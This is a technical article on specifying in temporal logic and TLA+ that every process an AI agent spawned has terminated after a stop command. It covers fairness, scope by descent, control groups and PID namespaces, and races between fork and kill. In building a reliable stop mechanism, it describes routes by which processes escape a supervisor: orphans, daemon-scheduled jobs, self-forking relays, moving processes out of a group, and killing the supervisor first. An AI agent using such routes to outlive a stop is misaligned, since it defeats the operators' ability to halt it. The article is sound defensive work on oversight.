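# Formally specifying that every spawned process has been terminated

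## Processes, stop commands and temporal logic

A program can start other programs, and those can start more. Telling the first program to stop does not necessarily stop the others. A termination guarantee is a precise statement that every process in an agreed range will end after the stop command. Temporal logic suits such a statement because stopping involves a sequence of moments, while ordinary logic describes only one.

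Suppose an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses which commands to run, is working on a software project. It runs a build script, which forks a helper, a second program that compiles files in the background. The agent also asks a scheduling service to run a job in ten minutes. Then someone presses stop. "Everything has stopped" could mean that the script has ended, that the script and the helper have both ended, or that the job has also been removed from the scheduler's queue, where it is not yet a running program. The person who pressed stop may have meant any of these, or may not have thought about it.

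### Processes and signals

A process is a running instance of a program, with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number called its process identifier (PID), and may reuse that number after the process ends. On Linux and similar systems, a process (the parent) creates another (the child) by calling fork, which makes a near-copy of the parent. The child often then loads a different program. So the build script is a child of the agent, and the helper is a child of the script.

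Killing a parent process does not generally kill its children. If the script ends before the helper, the helper becomes an orphan. The kernel assigns it a new parent, commonly the first process on the system, and it keeps running. A search that follows parent links down from the agent will then miss it. The scheduling service is a daemon, a long-running background service that may start processes at another program's request. The job it starts is the daemon's child, and no parent link ever connected that job to the agent.

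A program can end another process by having the kernel send it a signal, a short numbered notice. Programs can catch or ignore most signals, but they cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, which makes the kernel end the process without running any more of its code. A signal must be sent to a specific target, usually a PID, and a program that works through a list of PIDs can miss a process created by a fork after it made the list. Linux partly solves this with control groups (cgroups), which child processes inherit and which the kernel can kill as a unit. If the agent started in its own control group, the script and the helper are in it too, even if orphaned, unless something with the necessary permission has moved them. The scheduled job is outside the group because it inherits its group from the daemon.

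### States and behaviours

The logic leaves out almost all of this detail. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) sets out the theory behind TLA+, Lamport's specification language. In this theory, a state is an assignment of values to variables, and a behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. Four variables are enough for the build example. The table shows one possible behaviour, in which a supervisor (the program that carries out the stop) deals with the script and the helper but misses the job.

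| State | What has just happened | stopped | script | helper | job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent has started the script | false | running | none | none |
| 1 | The script forks the helper | false | running | running | none |
| 2 | The agent submits the job | false | running | running | queued |
| 3 | The system accepts the stop command | true | running | running | queued |
| 4 | The supervisor kills the script | true | ended | running | queued |
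| 5 | The supervisor kills the helper | true | ended | ended | queued |
| 6 | The daemon starts the job | true | ended | ended | running |
| 7, 8, … | The job finishes, and nothing changes again | true | ended | ended | ended |

The state numbers give only the order of the states. Lamport warns that a microsecond may pass before one state and a day before the next. Most of the scheduler's ten minutes fall between states 5 and 6, but the table doesn't show this. A specification with a deadline therefore has to represent time explicitly.

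The last row repeats for ever because a behaviour is infinite even if the program stops. Lamport calls any behaviour that ends by repeating one state for ever "halting", whatever the cause, and reserves "terminating" for a program that stops because it has finished its task. Operating-system usage is looser and also counts a process as terminated if SIGKILL stopped it before it finished.

### Always, eventually, leads to

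Amir Pnueli, a computer scientist, had the idea in 1977 of using temporal logic to state such requirements without mentioning times or state numbers. The method needs one basic operator, □, which one reads "always". The formula □F is true of a behaviour when F is true of what remains of the behaviour after one removes its first n states, for every n from zero upwards. If F is a plain condition on states, this comes to F being true in every state. Two further operators follow by definition:

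```
◇F      means   ¬□¬F          (eventually F)
F ⇝ G   means   □(F ⇒ ◇G)     (F leads to G)
```

¬ means "not", ⇒ means "implies", and ◇F means "eventually F". "Eventually" includes the present, so ◇F is true even if F is true now and never again. "F leads to G" means that whenever F is true, G is true then or later.

Three formulas can be tried against the table:

```
□(stopped ⇒ job ≠ "running")
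stopped ⇝ (helper = "ended")
stopped ⇝ (job = "ended")
```

The first formula is false because of state 6. The second is true because stopped holds from state 3 on, and in each of those states the helper either has ended or is about to. The third is also true, although the job began only after the person pressed stop. The job then ran in full and finished, and ⇝ requires only that it finish eventually. Both leads-to formulas are also true of any behaviour in which nobody presses stop, because stopped never holds.

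◇F requires F to be true at only one moment, which is sometimes too weak. ◇□F is stronger and means that from some point on, F is always true. Lamport uses this form for process termination, where a process is eventually done and stays done. The reverse order, □◇F, means that F is true infinitely often, possibly with gaps. Leads-to formulas can also be chained. If stopped leads to the supervisor sending SIGKILL, and sending SIGKILL leads to the helper's end, then stopped leads to the helper's end, so an engineer can argue for the two links separately.

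### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a property is a set of behaviours, and a system has the property when all its possible behaviours are in the set. Informally, the two basic kinds are safety properties, which rule out something bad, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of both.

They require the bad thing in a safety property to be irremediable. P is a safety property if every behaviour outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The first of the three formulas is a safety property because once the job has run after the stop, in state 6, nothing later can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole behaviour in P. If the table is cut off after state 4, with the helper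 still running, stopped ⇝ (helper = "ended") may still come true, as it may after a year of logs that show the helper running.

So we can never refute a liveness property from a log alone, and such a property may seem of little use to a person waiting for a machine to stop. Lamport concedes that liveness is useless in theory, since "eventually" may mean in a billion years, but he argues that it is useful in practice. It is easier to prove that a program finishes eventually than that it finishes within a given time, and a program that never finishes certainly does not finish soon enough. Working out why it must finish also helps one judge how long it will take. This argument seems right, but it only supports using a liveness result as a first check on a stop mechanism, not as a substitute for a time limit.

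Many requirements combine safety and liveness. One example is the requirement that no new process starts between the stop and the helper's end, and that the helper does end. The first clause is a safety property and the second, read as a leads-to formula, is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that one can write any property as a conjunction of this kind, with one safety part and one liveness part. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every behaviour except those that are in S but not in P. The behaviours in both S and L are then exactly those in P. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose it is not. Then some finite beginning has no continuation in L, so all its continuations are in S but not in P. Removing them from S leaves a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S as the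 smallest.

The theorem is less remarkable than it first looks, because the same paper shows that, given at least two possible states, any property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. The split into safety and liveness is useful because each kind of property has its own method of proof. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall for ever.

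The theorem also doesn't cover every requirement for a stop button. Merz (2025), in *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+*, lists several kinds that lie outside the logic, including possibility and probability. "The operator can always press stop" is a claim about what might happen, and "the stop works in 99.9 per cent of cases" is a claim about frequencies. Neither is true or false of a single behaviour, so neither is a property in this sense.

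### The form of a TLA+ specification

So far the formulas describe what someone wants. TLA+ describes the system itself in the same logic, by a formula that is true of exactly the behaviours the system may have. The standard form is:

```
Init ∧ □[Next]_vars ∧ Fairness
```

This formula means that the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, every step is either a Next step or leaves all the variables in vars unchanged, and the system does not postpone forever the steps that Fairness covers.

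Next is usually a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is an action, a formula about two successive states in which a prime marks the later value. One action for the build example might be:

```
KillHelper ≜ ∧ stopped
             ∧ helper = "running"
             ∧ helper' = "ended"
             ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨stopped, script, job⟩
```

The first two lines give the conditions for the step, the third gives its effect, and the fourth keeps the other variables fixed. Without the fourth line, those variables could take any value in the next state, because an action is a condition on a pair of states rather than a command like those in a programming language.

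The brackets in [Next]_vars stand for "Next, or no change in vars". Steps with no change are called stuttering steps. Lamport explains the need for them with a clock that shows hours and minutes. If its formula required that display to change at every step, the formula would be false of a clock that also shows seconds, because the seconds change sixty times for each change of the minute. The build example needs stuttering steps too, because the scheduling service also runs jobs for other customers, and these change the world without changing the agent's four variables. Stuttering steps also let engineers combine descriptions of separate components, a use that Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) single out in *TLA-Verus*.

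Init ∧ □[Next]_vars does not limit how many stuttering steps may occur in a row. It allows a behaviour that follows the table up to state 3, where the system accepts the stop command, and then repeats state 3 forever. KillHelper remains possible but never happens, so the helper keeps running and stopped ⇝ (helper = "ended") is false, even though every step is allowed. Lamport regards this as a merit of the form, since the first two conjuncts state only what the system may do. The third conjunct states what it must do.

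Fairness conditions make use of the notion of an enabled action. An action is enabled in a state if some next state would complete a step of that action. The two standard conditions are these, where ⟨A⟩_vars is an A step that changes at least one of the variables:

```
WF_vars(A)  =  □( □ ENABLED ⟨A⟩_vars   ⇒  ◇⟨A⟩_vars )
SF_vars(A)  =  □( □◇ ENABLED ⟨A⟩_vars  ⇒  ◇⟨A⟩_vars )
```

Under weak fairness (WF), an action that stays enabled from some point on must eventually occur. Weak fairness of KillHelper is enough to guarantee that the helper in the example ends after the stop, provided that stopped never becomes false again. If the helper never ended, stopped and helper = "running" would both stay true, so KillHelper would stay enabled. By weak fairness, KillHelper would then occur and end the helper, which is a contradiction.

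Strong fairness (SF) applies to an action that is repeatedly enabled, even if it is also repeatedly disabled. Suppose the supervisor must hold a lock on the process list before it can kill anything, and the daemon keeps taking and releasing the same lock. KillHelper is disabled each time the daemon takes the lock, so weak fairness does not require it to happen, and the supervisor may wait for ever. Under strong fairness, KillHelper must eventually happen. Lamport reaches the same result for processes that compete for a lock. The specification assumes that the lock treats the supervisor this way, but whether it does depends on the machine. Any conclusion that rests on this assumption fails if the supervisor has crashed.

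Not every action should have a fairness condition. The action that accepts the stop command gets none, because nobody is obliged to press stop. A worse mistake is to write the desired result itself, stopped ⇝ (helper = "ended"), in place of Fairness. If Next includes a step by which the helper moves permanently out of the supervisor's reach, and no later step can end it, the added formula excludes every behaviour in which a stop comes and the helper has made that move. The specification then implies the guarantee only because its author has unknowingly ruled out the escape. Lamport shows a small algorithm in which two processes can block each other, and an over-strong fairness condition removes the deadlock in the same way, by ruling out the step that leads to it.

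Lamport's safeguard is machine closure, which requires that every finite run satisfying Init and □[Next]_vars can be extended to an infinite run that also satisfies the fairness conditions. He proves that weak and strong fairness of the actions that make up Next always meet this requirement, even when the set of actions is countably infinite. The infinite case matters here because, as Lamport notes, a program that creates processes can be described as having infinitely many of them, with only finitely many able to act at any time, and each may need its own fairness condition.

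An author who specifies a stop must choose what counts as stopped and what must be true over time. *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta* (Konnov, Kuppe and Merz, 2022) covers both choices for a related problem, how a network of computers detects that a shared computation has finished. An idle computer becomes active again when it receives a message, so the condition "terminated" requires that every computer is idle and no message is on its way. A job in the scheduler's queue is much like such a message. Two properties must hold over time. The safety property is that whenever the system has announced termination, it has terminated. The liveness property is that if the system has terminated, it eventually announces termination.

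A specification for a stop command must first define the scope of its guarantee. People disagree about whether the guarantee should cover the processes that the operating system can list, everything that the agent caused to run, or anything that can still produce effects. The specification must also define what has to be true of the things in scope over time, and people who agree on the scope may still not agree on this.

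## Each process ends, or all have ended together

Given an agreed scope, Live is the set of in-scope processes that have not terminated in the current state. If the scope covers everything in the build example, Live contains the script and the helper when the stop command arrives, and also the scheduled job once the daemon starts it. Two assumptions keep the formulas short: nobody resets the stop, so stopped stays true once it becomes true, and no process reuses the identity of an earlier one.

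In English, the guarantee might be "after the stop command, every process has terminated". At least three formulas fit that sentence:

```
(A)  □(stopped ⇒ ∀p ∈ Live : ◇(p ∉ Live))
(B)  stopped ⇝ (Live = ∅)
(D)  □(reported ⇒ Live = ∅)
```

Here ∀p ∈ Live means "for every process p in Live", and ∅ is the empty set. A requires that every process in Live at any time after the stop eventually leaves Live. B requires Live to be empty at some moment, at the stop or later. In D, the sentence is a message on a screen, and reported is true while the system displays "every process has terminated". D requires Live to be empty whenever reported is true.

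C and E are both stronger than B. C, the lasting form, is the formula stopped ⇝ □(Live = ∅), which requires Live to become empty and stay empty. E, the deadline form, requires Live to be empty within a fixed time of the stop.

B implies A, because once Live is empty every process that was in it has left, but A does not imply B.

### A relay of short-lived processes

Let p1 be a process that forks a copy of itself, p2, and exits. The copy does the same, and so on without end. A shell script that starts itself in the background and exits behaves this way.

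| State | What has just happened | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system accepts the stop command | {p1} |
| 1 | p1 forks p2 | {p1, p2} |
| 2 | p1 exits | {p2} |
| 3 | p2 forks p3 | {p2, p3} |
| 4 | p2 exits | {p3} |
| 5, 6, … | Each new process forks the next one and exits | never empty |

In the relay, the nth process has left Live by state 2n, so A is true. For example, the hundredth process enters Live at state 197 and leaves at state 200. At state 2n the nth process's successor is already running, and at state 2n + 1 two processes are running. Live is therefore never empty, so B is false.

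A time limit on each process would not help, since every process in the relay ends within three steps of starting. A cap on the number of processes running at once would not help either, unless the cap is one, because the relay never needs more than two. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Verification and Monitoring for First-Order LTL with Persistence-Preserving Quantification* (2022), call a system state-bounded if there is a fixed limit on the number of objects in any one state. They point out that infinitely many objects may still appear during a run.

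The two formulas differ in the order of their quantifiers. A requires each process to be gone by some moment, which can differ from process to process, while B requires a single moment at which every process is gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* lists the step from the first pattern to the second, ∀xFφ(x) → F∀xφ(x), among the invalid formulas of first-order temporal logic, where F means "at some later time". The step is invalid even if the set of objects never changes. For example, if everyone in an office will be on holiday at some time, it doesn't follow that the office will ever be empty.

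The office example works because people come back from holiday. Dead processes do not come back, so if there were only finitely many processes, B would follow from A, because Live would be empty after the last death. This argument fails for the relay because it has no last death.

A run violates A if one process stays in Live for ever, whereas it violates B if there is always some process in Live, even if it is a different process each time. *Verifying Temporal Heap Properties Specified via Evolution Logic* (Yahav, Reps and colleagues, 2003) draws the same distinction for a pointer, a variable that holds the location of an object in memory. It distinguishes a pointer that refers to the same object throughout a run from one that always refers to some object. Its web server example includes a close relative of A, the requirement that each worker thread waiting in a queue eventually leaves the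 queue. A busy server can meet this requirement even if the queue is never empty.

Someone who presses stop almost certainly wants at least B. If the relay is sending emails, each process can send one before it hands over, so the emails can continue forever even if A holds. A is still useful as a step in a proof, or for finding a single process that never terminates.

### Which kills must happen

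Whether a TLA+ specification implies B depends on its fairness conditions. Let the supervisor have one action for each process:

```
Kill(p) ≜ ∧ stopped
          ∧ p ∈ Live
          ∧ Live' = Live \ {p}
          ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨stopped, reported⟩
```

The third line removes p from Live. If the specification assumes weak fairness of Kill(p) for each p separately, then A holds, for the same reason that weak fairness of KillHelper was enough to end the helper.

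These fairness conditions are not enough for B, because the relay satisfies all of them without any kills. Weak fairness of Kill(p1) requires a step only if Kill(p1) stays enabled, and p1 has exited by state 2. The same is true of every later process. Strong fairness doesn't help either, because it applies only to actions that are enabled infinitely often, and each process in the relay can be killed in at most three states. B also fails if we replace every "exits" in the table with "dies when the supervisor kills it", because the supervisor then kills infinitely many processes, but each only after that process has forked the next one.

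A single fairness condition on the action "kill some process in Live" would be weaker still. If we add to the relay a process q that only sleeps, the supervisor can keep killing the other processes forever without killing q, so even A fails.

There are two ways to get B. One is to prevent spawning after the stop by adding the condition ¬stopped to every action that can put a process into Live. Live is finite at the stop, because only finitely many steps have occurred and each has added finitely many processes, and no later step enlarges it. While Live is not empty, Kill stays enabled for each process in it until that process leaves, so Live eventually shrinks. If Live had n processes at the stop, it can shrink at most n times before it is empty. Yahav and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that loops over linked lists terminate, in which the set of items that the loop can still reach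 shrinks on every pass.

The ban on spawning need not take effect at once, as long as only finitely many processes join Live after the stop. The argument can then start from the last arrival. *Verifying Dynamic Pointer-Manipulating Threads*, by Noll and Rieger, includes among its example properties one that requires a program to spawn workers infinitely often. This may be desirable in a running service, but after a stop it lets the relay keep some process live even though each process is eventually killed.

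The other way to get B is a single action that empties the set:

```
KillAll ≜ ∧ stopped
          ∧ Live ≠ ∅
          ∧ Live' = ∅
          ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨stopped, reported⟩
```

Weak fairness of KillAll guarantees B even if processes keep forking. Suppose Live is never empty after the stop. KillAll is enabled in every later state, even though the members of Live keep changing. Weak fairness therefore requires KillAll to occur, which empties Live and contradicts the assumption. The specification now excludes the relay, in which KillAll is always enabled but never occurs.

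Lamport's WF1 rule, one of the proved lemmas in the temporal-logic library that Strelbytska and colleagues use, makes the difference between the two actions easy to see. The rule derives P ⇝ Q from weak fairness of an action, given three conditions:

1. Every step from a state where P is true leads to a state where P or Q is true.
2. A step of the action from a state where P is true makes Q true.
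3. The action is enabled whenever P is true.

Let P be "stopped is true and Live is not empty", and let Q be "Live is empty". KillAll meets all three conditions. Kill(p1) fails the second because other processes may survive it, and the third because p1 may already be gone while others remain.

Each remedy relies on a fact about the machine that the formulas cannot establish. The ban on spawning has to cover every way a process can enter Live, including being started by the daemon if the daemon's jobs are in scope. KillAll has to be a single indivisible step. A supervisor that reads a list of processes and kills them one by one is taking Kill(p) steps, whatever the command is called. KillAll also doesn't prevent a process outside the scope from later starting a new one inside it.

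### True reports

The person who pressed stop usually sees the system's report and not the processes themselves. D makes the report reliable, but a system that never reports anything satisfies D in every run, even one in which no process dies. B places no condition on reports, so a system can satisfy it while announcing success as soon as it accepts the stop and killing everything a minute later. The announcement is false for that minute. A specification therefore needs both formulas.

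Even together, B and D allow the system to kill everything and stay silent. D has the same form as the safety property in the termination-detection specification of Konnov and colleagues, and their liveness property rules out such silence. Nothing in their specification makes the computation terminate, however, because its only fairness condition is on the detection step. For a stop command one can require more:

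```
stopped ⇝ reported
```

This formula and D together imply B, because a report eventually follows a stop, and D requires Live to be empty when the report comes. In the relay, a system that satisfies D can never report, because the report would be false in every state. It still helps to state B separately, because if a check finds that a stop does not always lead to a report, checking B can show whether the killing failed or only the detection.

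D can also fail after a report that was true when the system made it. Konnov and colleagues show this by deliberately deleting the condition that only an active node may send a message. The model checker TLC, which explores the possible states of a specification, then finds a run in which a node sends a message after every node is inactive and the system has announced termination. The scheduled job in the build example could cause the same failure. Once the supervisor has killed the script and the helper, no process in scope is running, so B's requirement is met and a report would be true. If the daemon then starts the job while the report still stands, D becomes false. To avoid this, the system must either withdraw its report or satisfy C before it reports.

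### Processes that do not exist yet

A quantifies over processes, but when the stop arrives, p1 is the only process that exists in the relay. This problem did not arise in the build example, because the script, the helper and the job each had its own variable. Yahav and colleagues explain that giving each one its own variable does not work for Java programs, because the objects and threads a program creates as it runs have no fixed names and there is no limit on their number. A formula about them must use quantified variables, and its author must decide what the variables range over.

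The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes presentist quantifiers, which range over the objects that exist at the time in question, from eternalist quantifiers, which range over all past, present and future objects. "Every human is born after 1888" is false on the eternalist reading, but true today on the presentist reading if nobody born in 1888 or earlier is still alive.

Which processes a presentist quantifier covers depends on when it is evaluated. Suppose a specification requires, at the moment of the stop, that every process will eventually terminate. In the relay this covers only p1, so a supervisor that kills p1 and then does nothing satisfies it. Formula A avoids this because its quantifier is inside □ and is therefore evaluated again in every state after the stop, so it covers p2 from state 1 and p3 from state 3.

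A similar mistake is to argue that since each process now running will always be within the supervisor's reach, every process will always be within its reach. This argument relies on the Barcan formula, ∀xGφ(x) → G∀xφ(x), where G means "at all later times". According to the encyclopedia, if the quantifiers are presentist, the formula is valid exactly when the set of existing objects never gains a member. A ban on spawning after the stop ensures this, so a list of processes made at the stop is enough. Without the ban, the list may not be enough.

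Evolution logic, the language that Yahav and colleagues introduce, uses presentist quantifiers. A run is an infinite sequence of worlds, each with its own set of individuals, and a mapping connects each individual that survives a step with its counterpart in the next world. The logic has operators for the exact moments of an individual's birth and death. With words in place of their symbols, one of their examples is:

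```
□(∀v : born(v) ⇒ ◇died(v))
```

This means the program eventually frees whatever it allocates. A has the same pattern, with "in Live after the stop" instead of "born".

The eternalist choice is also open to an author who works in TLA+. Let Proc be a fixed set, possibly infinite, of all the identities that processes could ever have. A is then equivalent to:

```
∀p ∈ Proc : (stopped ∧ p ∈ Live) ⇝ (p ∉ Live)
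```

A process that does not exist yet is a member of Proc that is not in Live. The condition p ∈ Live is what logicians call an existence predicate. According to the encyclopedia, such a predicate lets a logic with a fixed set of objects imitate one in which the set varies. Yahav and colleagues accept that a fixed set would be equivalent for their purposes but find it less natural.

PIDs are a poor choice for the members of Proc because the kernel reuses them. With only two PIDs, process 1 could fork process 2 and exit, process 2 could fork a new process that receives PID 1 and exit, and so on. Each PID leaves Live repeatedly, so the formula is true of both, yet Live is never empty even though Proc is finite. The earlier argument that A implies B for finitely many processes fails here because a PID, unlike a dead process, can return to Live. A model needs identities that are never reused,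 such as a PID paired with a start time, provided that no two processes share both.

B and D avoid most of these difficulties. Yahav and colleagues identify two classes of specification that are easier to verify than the general case, and A seems to belong to one and B to the other. In A's class, each individual can be considered separately, so what happens to p1 doesn't affect what the formula requires of p2. In B's class, nothing connects individuals in different worlds. B depends only on whether Live is empty in each state, not on which processes were in it a moment earlier. B is therefore the simpler formula, although it demands more of the system.

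Verifying either formula can still be hard. In *On Model Checking the Dynamics of Object-Based Software*, Distefano identifies the infinite number of possible states as the main obstacle for programs that create objects as they run. Calvanese and colleagues prove that, without a bound on the number of objects in a state, no algorithm can decide in every case whether even a single plain condition eventually becomes true. Their proof uses the number of objects to store the counters of a simple abstract computer, so an algorithm that could decide this would also decide whether that computer ever reaches its final state.

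Calvanese and colleagues show that even with a bound on each state, the problem stays undecidable for formulas that may quantify over any object in the current state. It becomes decidable if a formula may follow an object only while the object persists. Formula A appears to fit this restriction, because it follows each process only until that process leaves Live. Engineers who use a model checker more often make the problem finite by allowing only a few process identities. In a model with five identities and no reuse, the relay has to end at p5.

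## The view that counts processes the operating system can list

Every formula from A to E refers to Live, so none has a definite meaning until someone defines the scope. On the narrowest view, the scope should be something the kernel records and can act on. An engineer can then check the guarantee by querying the kernel for in-scope processes, and enforce it by having the kernel terminate them. Neither is possible if the scope depends on facts the kernel doesn't record, such as why a program ran.

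O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Jobs*, from a book on Windows programming, describes a build much like the one in the running example. Microsoft's Visual Studio starts a compiler, which may start further processes, and if the user cancels the build, Visual Studio has to end them all. According to the chapter, this was notoriously difficult because Windows does not maintain a parent/child relationship between processes.

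The narrow view can be made precise in two ways. One defines scope by descent, so a process is in scope if a chain of forks links it to the agent. The other defines scope by membership in a particular group, which child processes inherit from their parents.

### Descent

A model that records each fork can express descent. Let alive be the set of processes on the machine that have not terminated, fresh be the set of identities that no process has used, and first be the process that adopts orphans.

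```
Fork(p, c) ≜ ∧ p ∈ alive
             ∧ c ∈ fresh
             ∧ alive'   = alive ∪ {c}
             ∧ fresh'   = fresh \ {c}
             ∧ parent'  = [parent  EXCEPT ![c] = p]
             ∧ creator' = [creator EXCEPT ![c] = p]
             ∧ UNCHANGED stopped

Exit(p)    ≜ ∧ p ∈ alive \ {first}
             ∧ alive'   = alive \ {p}
             ∧ parent'  = [c ∈ Proc ↦ IF parent[c] = p THEN first ELSE parent[c]]
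             ∧ UNCHANGED ⟨fresh, creator, stopped⟩
```

The EXCEPT lines mean that parent and creator stay as they were, except that both now give p for the new process c. The two differ only after an exit, when the dead process's children get a new parent but keep their creator. The scope is then:

```
Descends(p) ≜ ∃n ≥ 1 : creatorⁿ(p) = agent
Live        ≜ {p ∈ alive : Descends(p)}
```

Here creatorⁿ(p) is the result of applying creator n times, starting from p. Descends is the transitive closure of "forked", so it holds for the agent's children, their children, and so on. Since n has no upper limit, no finite list of cases such as "child, grandchild or great-grandchild" can replace Descends.

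The definition would fail with parent in place of creator. A Linux process can ask the kernel for its parent's PID. According to the Linux man-pages' *getpid(2)*, part of the standard Linux manual, the answer is the process that created it or, if that process has terminated, the one that adopted it. Suppose the script exits before the helper:

| What has just happened | parent[helper] | creator[helper] | Chain of parents | Chain of creators |
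|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script forks the helper | script | script | reaches the agent | reaches the agent |
| The script exits | first | script | misses the agent | reaches the agent |

In another run, the first process starts the helper itself, and the script exits without forking. Both runs end with the same values of alive, fresh and parent, but the helper is the agent's descendant in only one of them. So no condition on the current values of those variables can distinguish the two runs.

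The model therefore needs creator, a history variable, which is a variable added to record the past without affecting what the system does. No condition in Fork or Exit mentions creator, so removing it would not change how the other variables can behave.

A simpler history variable would also work. The set spawned starts empty, and each fork adds the child if the parent is the agent or is already in the set. By induction on the number of forks, spawned always contains exactly the processes for which Descends is true. So a kernel could track descent without a family tree by labeling each child of the agent, copying the label from parent to child at every later fork, and never letting anyone remove it.

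Some systems come close to recording descent. On Linux, a process can declare itself a subreaper, and an orphaned process gets its nearest living subreaper ancestor as its new parent, according to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024). If the agent has been a subreaper from the start, parent links lead from every living descendant back to the agent while the agent lives. But if one supervisor is the subreaper for two agents, orphans of both can become children of the supervisor, so the parent links no longer show which agent each orphan came from.

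FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, has a similar role called a reaper. According to the manual page reproduced by man.cx, the kernel can report which of the reaper's direct children each descendant came through. When two agents run under one reaper, this shows which agent each orphaned process came from. If a descendant is itself a reaper, the report omits that descendant's own descendants, according to the same page. FreeBSD's *Kill all descendants of the reaper* extended the kill operation to those processes, which the definition by transitive closure already included.

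### Listing processes, then killing them

A supervisor with a correct definition of descent can still fail to kill everything in scope if it uses the obvious method of reading the list of in-scope processes and then signaling each one. Suppose the list contains the script and the helper, but before the supervisor signals the helper, the helper forks a second helper to compile another file. The supervisor kills both listed processes and reports success while the second helper is still running.

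Let list be the value of Live when the supervisor read it. Killing every process in list ensures that list ∩ Live = ∅, but the supervisor must ensure that Live = ∅. The second follows from the first only if Live ⊆ list. This holds at the moment of reading, but any later fork by a process in Live makes it false.

Xen Project's *Killing Processes that Don't Want to be Killed* attributes the gap to the kernel's locks. Reading the process list and sending a signal are separate requests, and the kernel releases its lock on the list between them. A program like the relay in the previous section can fork and exit in that interval. According to the article, a thousand attempts would very likely succeed if the race were fair, but an attacker may have found a way to bias it.

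One way to close the gap is to repeat the listing until a pass finds nothing new. The *procctl.2* manual page for DragonFly BSD, a relative of FreeBSD, describes a loop that kills a process under the reaper, waits for it to end, and repeats until none remain. According to the page, this is guaranteed to eventually remove every process started directly or indirectly under the reaper. The loop alone does not guarantee this for the relay, because the loop takes Kill(p) steps and may never finish. It succeeds if the forking stops or if the loop eventually outpaces the forking.

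The loop must finish, and its last pass must also be reliable. FreeBSD ran into this problem in 2022. FreeBSD's *Fix a race between fork(2) and PROC_REAP_KILL subtree* made the kernel repeat its walk over the descendants until it found no new processes to signal. The next change, *Fix another race between fork(2) and PROC_REAP_KILL subtree* (kib, 2022), dealt with a child that might not yet be visible to the walk. It stops all the descendants first, so that none can be in the middle of a fork when the kernel looks for them.

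Stopping them sometimes interrupts processes that are waiting inside the kernel, as the developer kib notes in a proposed change of February 2026. He also writes that the operation must signal all descendants, including those "forked but not yet fully linked". The Fork action above creates a process in one step, but a kernel takes several, so a model with this action cannot show the kind of race that FreeBSD had to fix.

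A third remedy is that whenever a process forks, the kernel checks whether a kill is in progress and, if so, kills the child as well. Linux does this for control groups.

### Membership

Membership replaces the chain of forks with a group label. Let group[p] be the group of process p, and let G contain the agent's group and any groups nested inside it. Each fork copies the label:

```
group' = [group EXCEPT ![c] = group[p]]
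Live   ≜ {p ∈ alive : group[p] ∈ G}
```

If the agent was in G before its first fork, and nothing ever moves a process out of G, this version of Live contains every living descendant of the agent. It also contains the agent, which the person wants to stop anyway.

Most systems allow some moves, and then a process can leave Live without dying. B would be true of a run in which every process in the group moved to another group and kept running. Membership therefore needs a further safety property, that a process leaves Live only by terminating:

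```
□[∀p ∈ Live : p ∈ Live' ∨ p ∉ alive']_vars
```

The process group, an older Unix feature, fails this test because an ordinary process can change its own group, as Xen Project points out. User accounts work better because an ordinary process can't change its user ID. The kernel can also signal all of a user's processes while holding its lock on the process list, so no fork can complete between signals. This approach requires a separate user account for each agent and some care to stop the agent's processes from killing the supervisor first.

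#### Control groups

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's authoritative description of control groups, specifies that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in the group its parent belongs to at the time. Moving a process does not move its existing descendants. So if a supervisor puts the agent into a group only after the agent has started the script, the script stays outside the group, and so does any helper the script forks later.

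A process can leave its group if someone with enough permission moves it. An administrator can delegate part of the tree of groups to a less privileged user, who may then rearrange processes within that part. Moving a process between groups requires write access to the membership file of their nearest common ancestor. If the user tries to move a process out of the delegated part, that ancestor lies above the part, where the user lacks write access, so the kernel refuses. The safety property above therefore depends on permissions, which don't stop an agent with full administrator rights from moving processes out.

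Each group other than the root has a file named cgroup.kill. When a supervisor writes "1" to it, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in that group and in all groups below it. According to Heo, the operation will "deal with concurrent forks appropriately" and is safe against concurrent moves. *cgroup* (Brauner, 2021), the patch that proposed the file, explains that the kernel holds a lock that prevents moves and sets a flag on each group while it goes through that group's processes. At the end of each fork, the kernel checks the flag and kills the child if it is set. This comes close to the previous section's KillAll action, although the Linux kernel's 2025 *cgroup* fix had to close a remaining race between the flag and a fork.

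Another file contains a value called populated, which is 1 if the group or any group below it has a live process, and 0 otherwise. Heo adds that programs can ask to be notified when it changes. On this definition of scope, a supervisor can therefore check the condition Live = ∅ in B and D by reading a single value.

Brauner lists some exceptions. The kernel does not kill its own threads, so a group that contains one never becomes empty, although such threads should normally be only in the root group. A caller inside the group dies with it, so the supervisor has to be outside the group to report anything afterwards. Brauner also describes a kill as an event, unlike freezing, which puts a group into a lasting state. The kernel clears the kill flag after going through the processes, so a process added to the group afterwards runs normally. cgroup.kill can support B, but C needs something more.

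#### PID namespaces

A PID namespace is a set of processes with their own numbering. Containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, commonly use PID namespaces. According to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, the rule is stricter than the one for control groups, because the kernel permanently fixes a process's namespace at creation. A process can have its later children placed in another namespace, but only one nested inside its own, so neither it nor its descendants can leave its namespace by forking. When a process creates a namespace for its later children, only those children enter it, and the process itself stays outside.

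If the first process in a namespace terminates, the kernel kills all the others with SIGKILL, and any later attempt to create a process there fails. With the namespace as the scope, this gives C as well as B. The same happens if the first process crashes, so an engineer can make the supervisor the first process to ensure that its crash ends the agent's processes.

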